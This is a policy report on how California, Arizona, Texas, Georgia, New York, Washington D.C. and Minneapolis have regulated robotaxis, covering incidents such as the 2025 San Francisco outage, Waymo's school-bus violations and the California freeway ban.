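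Only the first of these went to a vote of the commissioners before service could begin. Under the commission's rules, its staff can approve later expansions if they fall within what the commissioners have already authorized. Opponents of the 2024 expansion asked the commissioners to review the staff's approval, but the commissioners upheld it that June. A city that had argued unsuccessfully against the first permit therefore had few chances to argue its case again as the service grew.

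In November 2025, Waymo was giving more than 1 million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News. The state counted about 1.5 million for September 2026. Some people vandalized the cars, but many others were willing to pay for rides.

### The December 2025 power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic signals over a wide area. Autonomous vehicles reportedly stalled more than 1,500 times. City dispatchers who called Waymo for help with blocked streets waited as long as 53 minutes. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

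Waymo later said that its cars were designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote-assistance staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many asked at once that the answers came slowly, and the cars waited in the road.

A human driver confused at a dark intersection blocks only that intersection, but robotaxis share software and remote staff, so a citywide problem can stop many of them at once, just when emergency crews most need clear streets. San Francisco's agencies had warned about stalled cars blocking transit and fire crews almost three years earlier, when the fleets were much smaller.

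The state responded in part through the California DMV's April 2026 rule update, which covers the keep-out orders created by AB 1777. Under these orders, a company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area for as long as an emergency official specifies, according to the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*.

The commission took up the problem while reviewing Waymo's next expansion. On May 1, 2026, more than four months after the outage, its staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its response teams, its measures for limiting disruption and its messages to riders. The staff found that the answer addressed its question. Huneycutt's letter does not mention any test of whether those procedures would work in another blackout.

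### San Diego's objections

San Diego began objecting before Waymo had carried any public riders there. The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System (MTS) runs the region's buses and trolleys and regulates taxis and other vehicles for hire in ten cities (KPBS, 2026). In November 2025, its taxi advisory committee asked the governor and the legislature to give cities a say, or even a vote, on driverless services. The committee also wanted to keep the cars out of the city's airport (Times of San Diego, 2025).

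The full MTS board passed a resolution against the expansion in January 2026. Sean Elo-Rivera, a city council member who chaired the taxi committee, complained that small businesses and drivers "jump through endless hoops" while a company like Waymo gets "a 20-day desk review". The comparison is unfair to the state, because 20 days is how long the public has to protest a filing. The commission's staff took 28 weeks to decide on this one.

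Local opinion was divided. The Times of San Diego (2026) reported that the San Diego Seniors Community Foundation called the board's position "deeply disappointing". The foundation supported safety standards and help for workers but objected to blanket opposition.

In its protest to the commission, MTS said it feared that Waymo cars would block streets or trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco outage. It also expected harm to the taxi industry, which it regulates, and said cities and counties should have a say in whether these services come to their communities. The taxi committee filed a separate protest about jobs and small operators.

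The commission also received 29 letters in support, from groups including chambers of commerce, organizations for blind people, Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the California Bicycle Coalition. Many expected fewer crashes or easier travel for people who cannot drive. The number of letters is weak evidence of what San Diegans wanted, because most of the groups were based elsewhere in the state. But the letters show that a transit agency with a stake in the taxi business was not speaking for everyone affected.

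Commission staff rejected both protests without deciding whether the warnings were correct. The rules allow protests for reasons such as a serious error in the filing or a conflict with the law, but not for policy objections to a request that follows rules the commission has already set. Huneycutt wrote that local control and competition with taxis belonged in a separate proceeding on statewide AV policy, and that the DMV was responsible for whether the cars could drive safely.

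However, the DMV had approved the new territory on November 21, 2025, almost three months before protests were due at the commission. MTS raised its concern about trolley tracks with the commission, which would not consider it, after the DMV, the responsible agency, had made its decision.

California also treats robotaxis differently from taxis. The commission licenses robotaxis as charter-party carriers, a state category for hired cars with prearranged trips, such as limousines. MTS could therefore regulate taxis but not robotaxis, even for the same trip.

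### From state approval to the trolley tracks

San Diego's city council voted unanimously on September 14, 2026, to ask the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). The commission had given its approval a month earlier, and Waymo was already carrying riders in the city.

The resolution called on the legislature and Governor Gavin Newsom to "restore local control over autonomous vehicle passenger service", as KOGO News' *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?* (2026) reported before the vote. It also asked for worker protections and backed a federal bill on how AV companies coordinate with emergency crews. The resolution could not stop or limit the service, and Waymo opened to everyone in San Diego a month later.

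On November 17, a Waymo car got stuck on trolley tracks at a crossing near the County Center/Little Italy station in downtown San Diego. The gates were down and the warning lights were flashing. The car backed through a gate arm to get off the tracks, damaging the barrier, according to *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents. There were no reports of a train hitting the car. The entry relies on press reports and a widely shared video and links to no regulator's finding, so the cause remains unclear.

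MTS had named trolley tracks in its protest nine months earlier. The incident shows that the agency's concern was realistic and specific to San Diego's streets, though a single case does not prove that robotaxis are worse than human drivers, who also get stuck on tracks. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that local transportation officials again called for more local control the day after the incident, citing both it and a new state order about freeways.

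### The November freeway order

Waymo first offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (James, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*). On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. In June, the company filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen such incidents. It kept its cars off freeways until late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

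The fix did not last. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

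On November 11, the DMV changed Waymo's deployment permit to bar driverless cars from freeways. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). He said the restrictions and corrective actions from May had not prevented the new incidents. The public learned of the order on November 17, six days after it took effect.

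The order applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo must show the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it can return to California's freeways. The DMV set no deadline, and by early December 2026 it had not announced that the restriction was over.

The order also left Waymo free to use ordinary streets, where most of the cities' complaints arose. In the week after the order became public, storms flooded parts of San Francisco. Waymo cars had caused backups in earlier flooding, and the company paused its whole San Francisco service at 4 a.m. on November 23, before the storms arrived. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) quoted Mayor Daniel Lurie as saying, "We appreciate [the company's] decision." In the 2025 outage, Waymo had stopped service only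 after its cars were already blocking traffic.

### What the cities predicted and what the state caught

The cities were right about obstruction. San Francisco warned in January 2023 that stalled cars would block transit and emergency crews. The December 2025 outage caused such stalls on a much larger scale, and the state tightened its rules on emergency coordination in April 2026, more than three years after the warning. MTS was also right that a Waymo could end up on the trolley tracks.

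The state moved much faster when it saw a direct threat to life. The DMV halved Cruise's fleet within a day of the fire truck collision. It suspended the company 22 days after the dragging and 11 days after receiving the full video. In November 2026, the DMV took six days to bar Waymo from freeways. That count understates the state's delay, because similar incidents had happened in May and the DMV had let the cars return after an inadequate fix.

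Neither city had focused its protest on the failures that led to the harshest state orders. San Francisco did not foresee a car dragging someone after a crash, and Waymo was not yet selling freeway rides when the city protested in 2023. A local veto might have kept those cars away by blocking the whole service, but there is little sign that city officials would have found the software faults sooner than the DMV did.

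A condition on the service's growth might have done more about the stalls. For example, the commission could have required a company to show that its remote staff could handle a citywide signal failure before adding more cars. San Francisco made a similar request when it asked for gradual expansion and better data, though nobody can know whether such a test would have been hard enough to expose the problem.

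The stalls also don't fall clearly under either state agency's review. The DMV assesses whether the cars pose an unreasonable risk of a crash or injury, while the commission's review mainly covers the passenger service. A robotaxi that stops safely in front of a bus, with its rider unharmed, can pass both reviews even if it delays forty other people behind it.

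## What happened in states that barred cities from regulating?

Arizona and Texas let driverless cars onto city streets without city approval. When an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the governor decided how to respond. When Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses in Austin, nobody in the city could suspend the service, so the school district sent its videos to the company and to federal investigators.

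### Arizona's invitation to Uber

In 2015, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, ordered state agencies to support the testing of autonomous vehicles. The next year, Uber began testing in San Francisco without a California permit, and the state's DMV revoked the cars' registrations. Ducey promised Uber "open arms and wide open roads", and the company trucked the cars to Arizona, which did not require a testing permit. On March 1, 2018, Ducey issued a second order that allowed cars with nobody at the wheel, as long as the company operating them certified in writing that they could obey traffic law and stop safely if the software failed.

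Seventeen days later, one of Uber's Volvos hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe at night. The human monitor in the car was looking at her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labeled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Each time the software changed the label, it discarded its record of her movement, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software predicted a crash, it waited another second before acting, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless hard braking. Uber had also turned off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software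 was driving, and months before the crash it had cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

The NTSB gave the monitor's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors, and recommended that the state make companies submit a safety plan for expert review before they test. Ducey had suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Uber closed its Arizona program that May, but other companies continued theirs. In 2021, the legislature put written self-certification into state law.

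A local veto might not have saved Herzberg. Uber was still testing, so a rule covering only paid rides would not have applied. A rule covering tests could have kept the car off the road, but only if Tempe had refused all testing or had asked about crew sizes and emergency brakes.

Waymo started charging for rides in Phoenix's suburbs nine months after the crash, mostly with human monitors in the cars, and opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. The Phoenix area has since become one of its largest markets. Waymo handled problems there through the federal recall system. In December 2023, two of its cars hit the same improperly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other, and in May 2024 another hit a utility pole in an alley. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo recalled its software after each incident.

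### How Austin tracks cars it cannot regulate

In October 2023, Austin's council heard that under Texas's ban on city regulation, the city could neither make companies share data nor bar their cars from parts of town, according to the Austin Monitor (2023). Four companies were operating there at the time, and police officers and firefighters described run-ins with their cars.

The city could still collect reports from its departments and from residents who call 311, its non-emergency line. It uses them for a public dashboard, and staff pass them on to the companies and the state transportation department. Jen Weaver, a member of the city's Downtown Commission, complained to KVUE that public employees were now handling communication that the companies should have wanted to handle themselves.

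Between July 2023 and early December 2024, Austin logged 73 complaints about robotaxis, 31 of them from fire and police officials, according to Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024). By March 2026, The Texas Tribune (2026) put the total at 230 and noted that collisions were rare. Complaints rose from about four a month in the first period to about ten a month after that.

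Fleets grew over the same period, and the city has no right to the mileage figures it would need to calculate a rate, so the increase does not show that the cars got worse. The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page also warns that staff do not validate the reports and leave out anything that people only post on social media. The log is better suited to finding a bad intersection or a recurring mistake, and staff mostly use it that way. Bray's (2025) briefing for a city commission, *Autonomous Vehicle Update*, listed finding patterns, giving companies feedback and informing state and federal agencies among the log's purposes.

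Austin can also enforce traffic law against driverless cars. Police have no driver to ticket, but they can file a complaint with the court, and the city can cite the cars for illegal parking.

### Waymo and the school buses

In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The news prompted the Austin school district to review footage from its own buses, whose cameras record cars that pass the extended stop arm. The district found violations by Waymo cars in the footage, although Travis Pickford, its assistant police chief, said bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*).

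On October 29, with 12 violations on record, the district's lawyers asked Waymo in writing to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in outstanding fines, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo replied on November 5 that software updates were in place.

The district wrote again on November 20. By then it had counted 19 violations, five of them since Waymo's assurance (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, 2025). In one of the five, a car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law.

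Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, told WSMV that Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined to stop operating" (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). The request would have suspended Waymo's service for more than eight hours every school day, including both rush hours. Waymo might have found it harder to refuse a narrower request, such as keeping away from bus routes while children were boarding.

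On November 24, the federal regulator NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had met the demand to stop running at those hours, or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In early December, the district also helped Waymo's engineers with tests in a parking lot.

Waymo filed a recall on December 10 covering 3,067 vehicles. In the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company attributed the violations to a feature meant to keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what others on the road would do. After that, the software could determine that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and drive the car on to clear the road.

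Although the filing was legally a recall, no car had to leave the street because Waymo had already installed the new software between November 5 and November 17. The company reported no collisions and linked 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the 19 violations the district had counted.

### Did the software fix work?

The violations continued. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for an Austin bus that was picking up students. It then sent remote-assistance staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Here a person gave the car the wrong answer, whereas the recalled software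 had itself made cars move when they should have waited.

The district recorded another violation two days later. By late January it had recorded about two dozen, and the NTSB had opened its own investigation. The NTSB later added a case from March 25, according to Talk 1370.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after the company said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The figures from Austin show the opposite pattern, since the district had counted 19 violations before the update was complete and reported only a handful afterward. NHTSA must therefore know of many incidents that the Austin district never announced, whether there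 or in other cities. The public cannot check this because the agency has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Part of that period was summer vacation, when few school buses run. Cars are also cited only when a camera or police officer catches them, so some violations may have gone uncited.

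Human drivers pass school buses too. Five other vehicles went past the same bus on January 12, four of them before the Waymo car moved. The Austin district's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes, according to School Transportation News, so Waymo accounts for a tiny share. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). He could be right, but the raw counts can't show it unless we also know how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus.

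School officials complained instead that Waymo did not learn. Only about 1 percent of human drivers repeat the offense, while Waymo had done so 24 times, according to School Transportation News. The comparison is unfair in one way, because it sets single drivers against a company with well over a hundred cars in the city. But all those cars run the same software, which companies present as an advantage because one correction should reach every car at once. The district had good reason to expect that a fix announced on November 5 would work.

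### The state's new authorization system

During this dispute, Texas was building the system that now lets the state suspend a robotaxi company. The 2025 law, which also lifted a ban on state agencies regulating AVs, took effect on September 1 of that year. The state then had to write detailed rules, the last of which took effect on February 27, 2026, and companies had another 90 days to comply. They did not need an authorization to operate until May 28, 2026, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

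All the school-bus violations that Austin's school district had made public by the spring happened before any company needed an authorization that the state could suspend.

Applications are free, and Tesla was on the state's list of authorized operators on the first day, according to the trade site EVMagz. Around that time, Tesla had 42 vehicles registered in the state and Waymo 577, according to CNBC figures repeated by TeslaMagz.

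Anyone can now send the state a complaint through a website, which the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles announced in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). But a robotaxi that makes an ambulance take another street would probably not meet the law's serious-injury threshold. Driving past a bus while a child is in the road might meet it, though the company would get time to fix the problem first.

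### Tesla's arrival in Austin

Austin learned when Tesla's robotaxis were coming much as everyone else did, when Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that a paid service would start in the city in June. A few days before the launch, Democratic state legislators asked Tesla to wait until September, when the new state law would take effect. Tesla started on June 22 anyway, carrying invited riders in a small number of Model Y cars with an employee in the front passenger seat.

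Soon after Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, videos showed the cars driving on the wrong side of the road and braking suddenly, and NHTSA contacted the company about the videos. The service had been involved in 14 crashes by early 2026, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*.

Five months is reasonable public notice, but Austin had no right to it. The city also had no right to know when the employees would leave the cars, which mattered more for safety than the launch date. Tesla said in early 2026 that it was removing them, according to Government Technology, but that August outside observers were still trying to work out whether it had. The new state system does not change this, because its listed requirements do not include notice to the city. The same was true when Tesla moved into Dallas and Houston.

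### Atlanta under the same kind of law

Waymo and Uber announced in September 2024 that they would bring robotaxis to Atlanta, and Uber's customers could ride in them from June 24, 2025. Under Georgia law, Mayor Andre Dickens's office could not grant or refuse a permit, but it could prepare the police, plan street closures and talk to the companies.

The school-bus video appeared about three months after the opening. Atlanta's public schools later recorded six violations. Like Austin's district, they asked Waymo not to offer rides while students were traveling to and from school, according to Education Week (2026). Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that Georgia legislators also noticed that the state's penalties for passing a school bus did not fit a car with no driver. Only the state could change those penalties.

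Atlanta had far fewer recorded violations than Austin, but its one video did more to start the federal investigation than two years of entries in Austin's incident log, probably because the video showed children getting off a bus, while most of the log entries were about traffic and emergency crews. Austin's cameras then provided a dated count of violations, which kept rising after the company said it had fixed the problem.

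News of the violations also reached cities where Waymo had not yet opened. WSMV, a Nashville television station, carried Sneed's account in December 2025. Waymo opened fully in Nashville the following June, and Tennessee law did not allow the city to require a working fix first.

### Publicity, federal complaints and goodwill

Early on March 1, 2026, about eight minutes after the first emergency call about a mass shooting in downtown Austin, a Waymo car stopped across Nueces Street in front of an ambulance. The ambulance took another route. A bystander's video spread widely, although emergency medical officials said the delay of about a minute had not affected the overall response.

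Five council members wrote to Waymo about it and invited the company to a public meeting on April 29, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Austin 6th Street shooting*. Waymo declined, saying it had already talked with officials, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Publicity had led the company to hold those private talks, but the council could not make it answer questions in public. At the meeting, emergency crews described robotaxis that failed to follow hand signals, and the city had by then logged 248 incidents, according to The Austin Chronicle. The agenda from the City of Austin (2026) included possible changes to what the city asks of state legislators on autonomous vehicles.

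Complaints to federal agencies achieved more. NHTSA can demand internal records and push a company toward a recall, and Waymo's recall filing gave Austin the first full explanation of why the cars were driving past school buses. But more than a year after opening its first investigation, the agency was still asking whether the fix had worked, and Waymo had kept carrying local passengers past those buses throughout. The NTSB made the school district a formal party to its investigation, so local officials can take part, but the board can only recommend changes.

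Voluntary cooperation worked best when it cost the company little. Austin gives companies map data on hospitals, fire stations, schools and special events. Its dispatch system also emails them about emergencies, and the city expects them to keep their cars at least 1,000 feet away for an hour. Waymo joined the parking-lot tests and takes reports from city staff. When the district asked for something expensive, Waymo refused and faced no penalty for refusing beyond $300 tickets.

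If the city had been able to require a permit, it could have limited robotaxis while the engineers worked on the problem. The school district is separate from the city government, so the council would first have had to take up the district's case and decide whether eight hours a day without robotaxis was reasonable. A state agency can also hold that power, as California's DMV did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

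## What happened where local approval was needed or demanded?

No robotaxi service had opened in New York, Washington, Minneapolis or Boston by early December 2026, although Waymo had sent test cars to all four. None of them had rejected a company's application to carry passengers in driverless cars, because none had a working process for considering one. The fights were over laws that would have created one, so officials argued more about robotaxis in general than about how any particular fleet drove.

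### New York's permit and the governor's retreat

In August 2025, New York City gave Waymo the first permit it had issued for testing AVs. The permit covered up to eight cars, each with a trained person behind the wheel. Waymo then filed 10 reports and met with the city's transportation department more than 20 times, according to *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026). The permit expired on March 31, 2026. Good test results could not have led to a driverless service, because state law still required a person in the driver's seat.

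In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed an exception in her budget that would have allowed pilot services in municipalities outside New York City that opted in. The state's motor vehicle department would have set the terms, and each company it selected would have paid $1 million. The opt-in requirement was a form of local approval, but New York City could not have opted in.

Hochul withdrew the proposal on February 19. Her spokesperson said that after conversations with legislators and others, "it was clear that the support was not there." The statement cited no crash or safety finding. The timing surprised people who follow state politics, because neither chamber of the legislature had published its response to the budget. Assembly Member Karines Reyes, who had sponsored a bill to ban robotaxis, told Streetsblog that she and her colleagues had not yet met as a group to discuss the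 plan (*Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs*, 2026).

Labor unions opposed the proposal. Street safety advocates were skeptical, as was the Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' group that Uber supports, which called driverless cars a threat to "safety, livelihoods, and the local economy". Waymo, disability advocates and the chair of the state senate's transportation committee supported the proposal, as did business groups from upstate, where towns are spread out and transit is more limited.

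Uber stood to both gain and lose from the withdrawal. Streetsblog described it as welcome news for the company, whose drivers would have faced new competition. But Uber offers Waymo rides through its app in Atlanta. It also helps fund the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby whose chief executive told Kachwala that the withdrawal was disappointing.

The unions seem to have mattered most. *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (Williams, 2026) reports that in 2026, groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, blocked bills that would have helped AV developers in at least eight states, including New York. A Teamsters spokesman said the union would fight any bill it considered dangerous that lacked human operators and "a right for local communities to determine their own regulations". Hochul's plan let communities outside the city decide whether to join,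 but local consent alone was not enough to win labor's support. The plan left the rules to the state and allowed cars with nobody at the wheel.

### Tesla's cars that needed no permit

Tesla's gold Cybercabs appeared in Manhattan and Brooklyn in the late summer of 2026. Unlike the Cybercabs carrying riders in Texas, these had a steering wheel and a person in the driver's seat. The city's transportation department treated the software as Level 2 driver assistance, so Tesla didn't need the permit that Waymo had needed. The department contacted Tesla only after its own staff spotted the cars.

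The city's reading of the rules is defensible, because New Yorkers drive cars with Level 2 systems every day without asking for approval. Oddly, though, it meant that Waymo, whose software can do all the driving, had to get approval and file reports for cars with a trained monitor. Tesla could send out a model it was already running as a robotaxi elsewhere, without filing reports to the city, as long as it described the software as needing supervision.

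Bruce Schaller, a transportation analyst who studied Uber's growth in New York, speculated to Khalifeh that Tesla might be trying to build public support before regulators could act. Uber did something similar in 2015. When the city considered limiting its cars, Uber added a feature to its app showing riders the 25-minute waits it said the limit would cause. The council never passed that limit, and the number of cars grew past 80,000. But Tesla was not yet carrying the public in New York, so it had few riders to mobilize.

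### Washington's six-year wait

Washington was one of the first places in the country to legalize self-driving cars. Google gave two local lawmakers a ride in a prototype in early 2012, and one of them thought such cars might be normal within a few years, according to The 51st's *What's the deal with self-driving cars in D.C.?*

In 2020, the D.C. Council ordered the District Department of Transportation (DDOT) to create a testing permit program. It separately told DDOT to recommend, by October 1, 2022, how the city could safely allow AVs for commercial and personal use. DDOT published draft testing rules in January 2022 but never finished them, and in July 2024 it was still looking for a consultant to help with the wider framework. This chronology comes from Masley's *What's blocking Waymo in DC and how can we fix it?*, a guide for people campaigning to legalize the cars.

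City officials blamed a spending freeze for part of the delay, but the District Department of Transportation was already more than two years past its deadline when Congress froze nearly $1 billion of the District's local funds in March 2025. Stephanie Dock, who runs the department's autonomous vehicle program, gave a more general reason on a 2025 panel. She said the department had to write rules before it could issue permits, and "the industry is changing a lot faster than our rulemaking structure" allowed.

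Waymo began mapping Washington in April 2024. The city had no permit program, and the D.C. Council passed a series of temporary laws that banned driverless testing without a permit, including the *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Requirement Congressional Review Emergency Amendment Act of 2025* (2025). It put the ban into permanent law in 2025. The ban was supposed to last until the District Department of Transportation (DDOT) offered a permit, but DDOT did not offer one.

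Councilmember Kenyan McDuffie introduced a bill to legalize robotaxis in July 2025. Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transportation committee, would not hold a hearing on it until DDOT delivered its recommendations, though the law did not require him to wait. He argued, reasonably, that the council needed expert analysis first, but waiting meant that the department could block the bill by being late. Allen said publicly that he didn't know what was causing the delay, and an anonymous official in the mayor's office told Axios that the office wasn't responsible for it.

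On April 15, 2026, DDOT (2026) released a review of how other places regulate AVs. The review made no policy recommendations, and Axios' *D.C. to release major robotaxi study this summer* (2026) noted that much of it dated from the second half of 2024, before Waymo had opened in most of its current cities. DDOT promised a second report, on legislation and implementation, for the summer. Allen introduced his own bill with two other council members on May 1, without waiting for that report.

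### What Allen's bill let the city refuse

The D.C. Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026) would have given the District a permit process, but DDOT could have denied a commercial permit on only three grounds: the company was not in good standing in the testing program, it had failed to supply required information, or its cars posed an unreasonable risk to public safety. The bill defined an unreasonable risk as one greater than the risk from "a human driver of average competence". DDOT could have used the company's record in other cities to judge that risk.

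Lost jobs and heavier traffic would therefore not have been grounds for refusing a company. The bill addressed them by limiting fleet size and charging companies per mile, which would have funded public transit and help for drivers. DDOT would not have had to hold a public hearing on each application. Anyone who wanted the city to keep robotaxis out to protect drivers had to defeat the bill itself.

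### Ten hours of testimony

The committee's hearing on July 13, 2026, lasted about 10 hours and drew more than 80 witnesses. AV companies, business associations and some community groups mostly supported the bill, while unions, ride-hailing drivers and some advocacy groups mostly opposed it, according to *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026).

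Much of the opposition was about work. Witnesses worried about the District's roughly 35,000 gig workers. The bill covered deliveries as well as passengers, and Bill Davis, president of Teamsters Local 639, told Velazquez (2026) that AVs could cut the hours or eliminate the jobs of a couple of thousand workers, including 1,500 UPS drivers. Helen Raynor, a security guard and SEIU 32BJ union member, drives for Uber and Lyft when her family of five has unexpected expenses. Those apps favor people who drive consistently, so she feared that a drop in demand would hurt occasional drivers like her.

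Waymo promised two service centers and hundreds of jobs. Its representative, Matthew Walsh, said demand would also grow for suppliers, since "we go through an incredible amount of tires" (Axios, *D.C. holds first hearing on legalizing Waymo and robotaxis*, 2026). The new jobs would not necessarily go to the people who lost income, and a fleet mechanic's fixed shifts would not suit someone who drives only when money is short. Walsh also said Waymo backed Allen's plan to fund retraining (Axios, *Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer*, 2026).

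Drivers who protested before the hearing argued that Washington's motorcades, street closures and security changes require human judgment. FOX 5 DC's *Protestors argue driverless cars could cost jobs in DC* also reported testimony from disabled people who welcomed robotaxis because ride-hailing drivers had illegally refused to carry their service dogs. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, other disabled witnesses feared that unless the law set explicit requirements, some of them would find robotaxis as hard to use as ride-hailing had been.

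Companies also disagreed with one another. Uber opposed the bill, arguing that it could give Waymo an effective monopoly (AutoTechInsight's *Uber opposes Washington, DC, robo-taxi bill over Waymo monopoly concerns*). The worry had some basis, because a first permit would have cost $6 million in fees and a company could apply only after 180 days and 250,000 miles of testing in the District. Waymo said it had already driven more than 300,000 miles there. Uber and Lyft also wanted the law to say explicitly that their apps could offer driverless cars alongside human drivers, a provision Waymo and Tesla considered unnecessary.

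The Sierra Club's *DC Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Needs Stronger Protections for Transit* (2026) accepted that AVs could make travel safer and more accessible, but called for stronger measures on congestion, public transit and privacy. Allen also raised privacy, telling Waymo that many people were worried the cars could see through their clothes. A Waymo manager said the cars could not.

### The November revision and the vote

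By the fall, the politics had become harder. On October 15, Janeese Lewis George, a council member and then the presumptive next mayor, wrote that the District was "facing a jobs crisis." She called rushing to legalize AVs irresponsible and asked the council not to do so that year. *JLG*, a post on a local news blog, reproduced her statement (Prince Of Petworth, 2026).

Allen's revised bill, dated November 9, offered labor much more. It would have given ride-hailing drivers, and contractors who repair the cars or their chargers, the right to organize and bargain collectively, which independent contractors generally lack under federal law. Rogers, who works for a think tank and praised the bill as the most comprehensive he had seen, wrote that no other city had tried to pair robotaxis with such a right. The bill would also have let the District limit the hours of remote-assistance staff and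 set how many cars each handled.

The revision would also have cut a company's starting cost for the maximum fleet of 200 cars from $6 million to $165,000, based on $15,000 to apply and $750 for each car. But Allen removed the process by which DDOT could later have allowed larger fleets. Any increase would have needed another act of the council, where drivers and unions could have fought it again.

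Allen's committee rejected the bill on November 12, two days after he unveiled the new text. According to Collins (2026), in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*, the disputed issues were job losses and public safety. These issues had also dominated the July hearing, so the concessions had not settled them.

The complaint about rushing is weak if it refers to the cars, because Rogers calculated that paid service would probably not have begun before 2028. The bill still needed funding, the mayor's signature and a 30-day review by Congress. DDOT would then have needed time to open applications, and companies would have had to complete 90 days and 75,000 miles of driverless testing. The complaint is stronger as a criticism of how the bill was handled, since two days is very little time to examine a labor right that no city has tried,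 or to find out whether unions would accept a different version.

The council's two-year term is about to end, so supporters will have to introduce a new bill in 2027. Until the law changes, Waymo can keep testing with a person at the wheel.

### Minneapolis and the paid monitor

Minnesota's legislature also failed to agree on a robotaxi law in 2026, though members of both parties thought the state needed one. That left a dispute over whether current law already let companies put driverless cars on the streets. Some Minneapolis council members believed it did, but two Democrats who work on transportation in the legislature, Representative Brad Tabke (CBS News, *Waymo's future in Twin Cities uncertain*, 2026) and Senator Scott Dibble (MPR News, *Waymo in Minneapolis*, 2026), believed it did not.

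Robin Wonsley and other progressives on the city council didn't want to wait for an answer, so they proposed an ordinance requiring AV companies to get a city license and put a licensed driver in the front seat of every car as a monitor, paid at least the minimum wage. The rule would take effect in October 2027, which Wonsley said would give the council time to adjust it as members learned more about safety and jobs.

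At the public hearing on September 22, several Uber and Lyft drivers said they feared for their incomes. Justin Salisbury, a blind resident, told the council that drivers sometimes cancel on him suddenly and that he might choose a driverless car if he could. Phoenix Stremski said her Tesla's driver assistance had tried to steer her into a 15-foot ditch near road construction. Her experience is weak evidence about Waymo, whose software and sensors are different.

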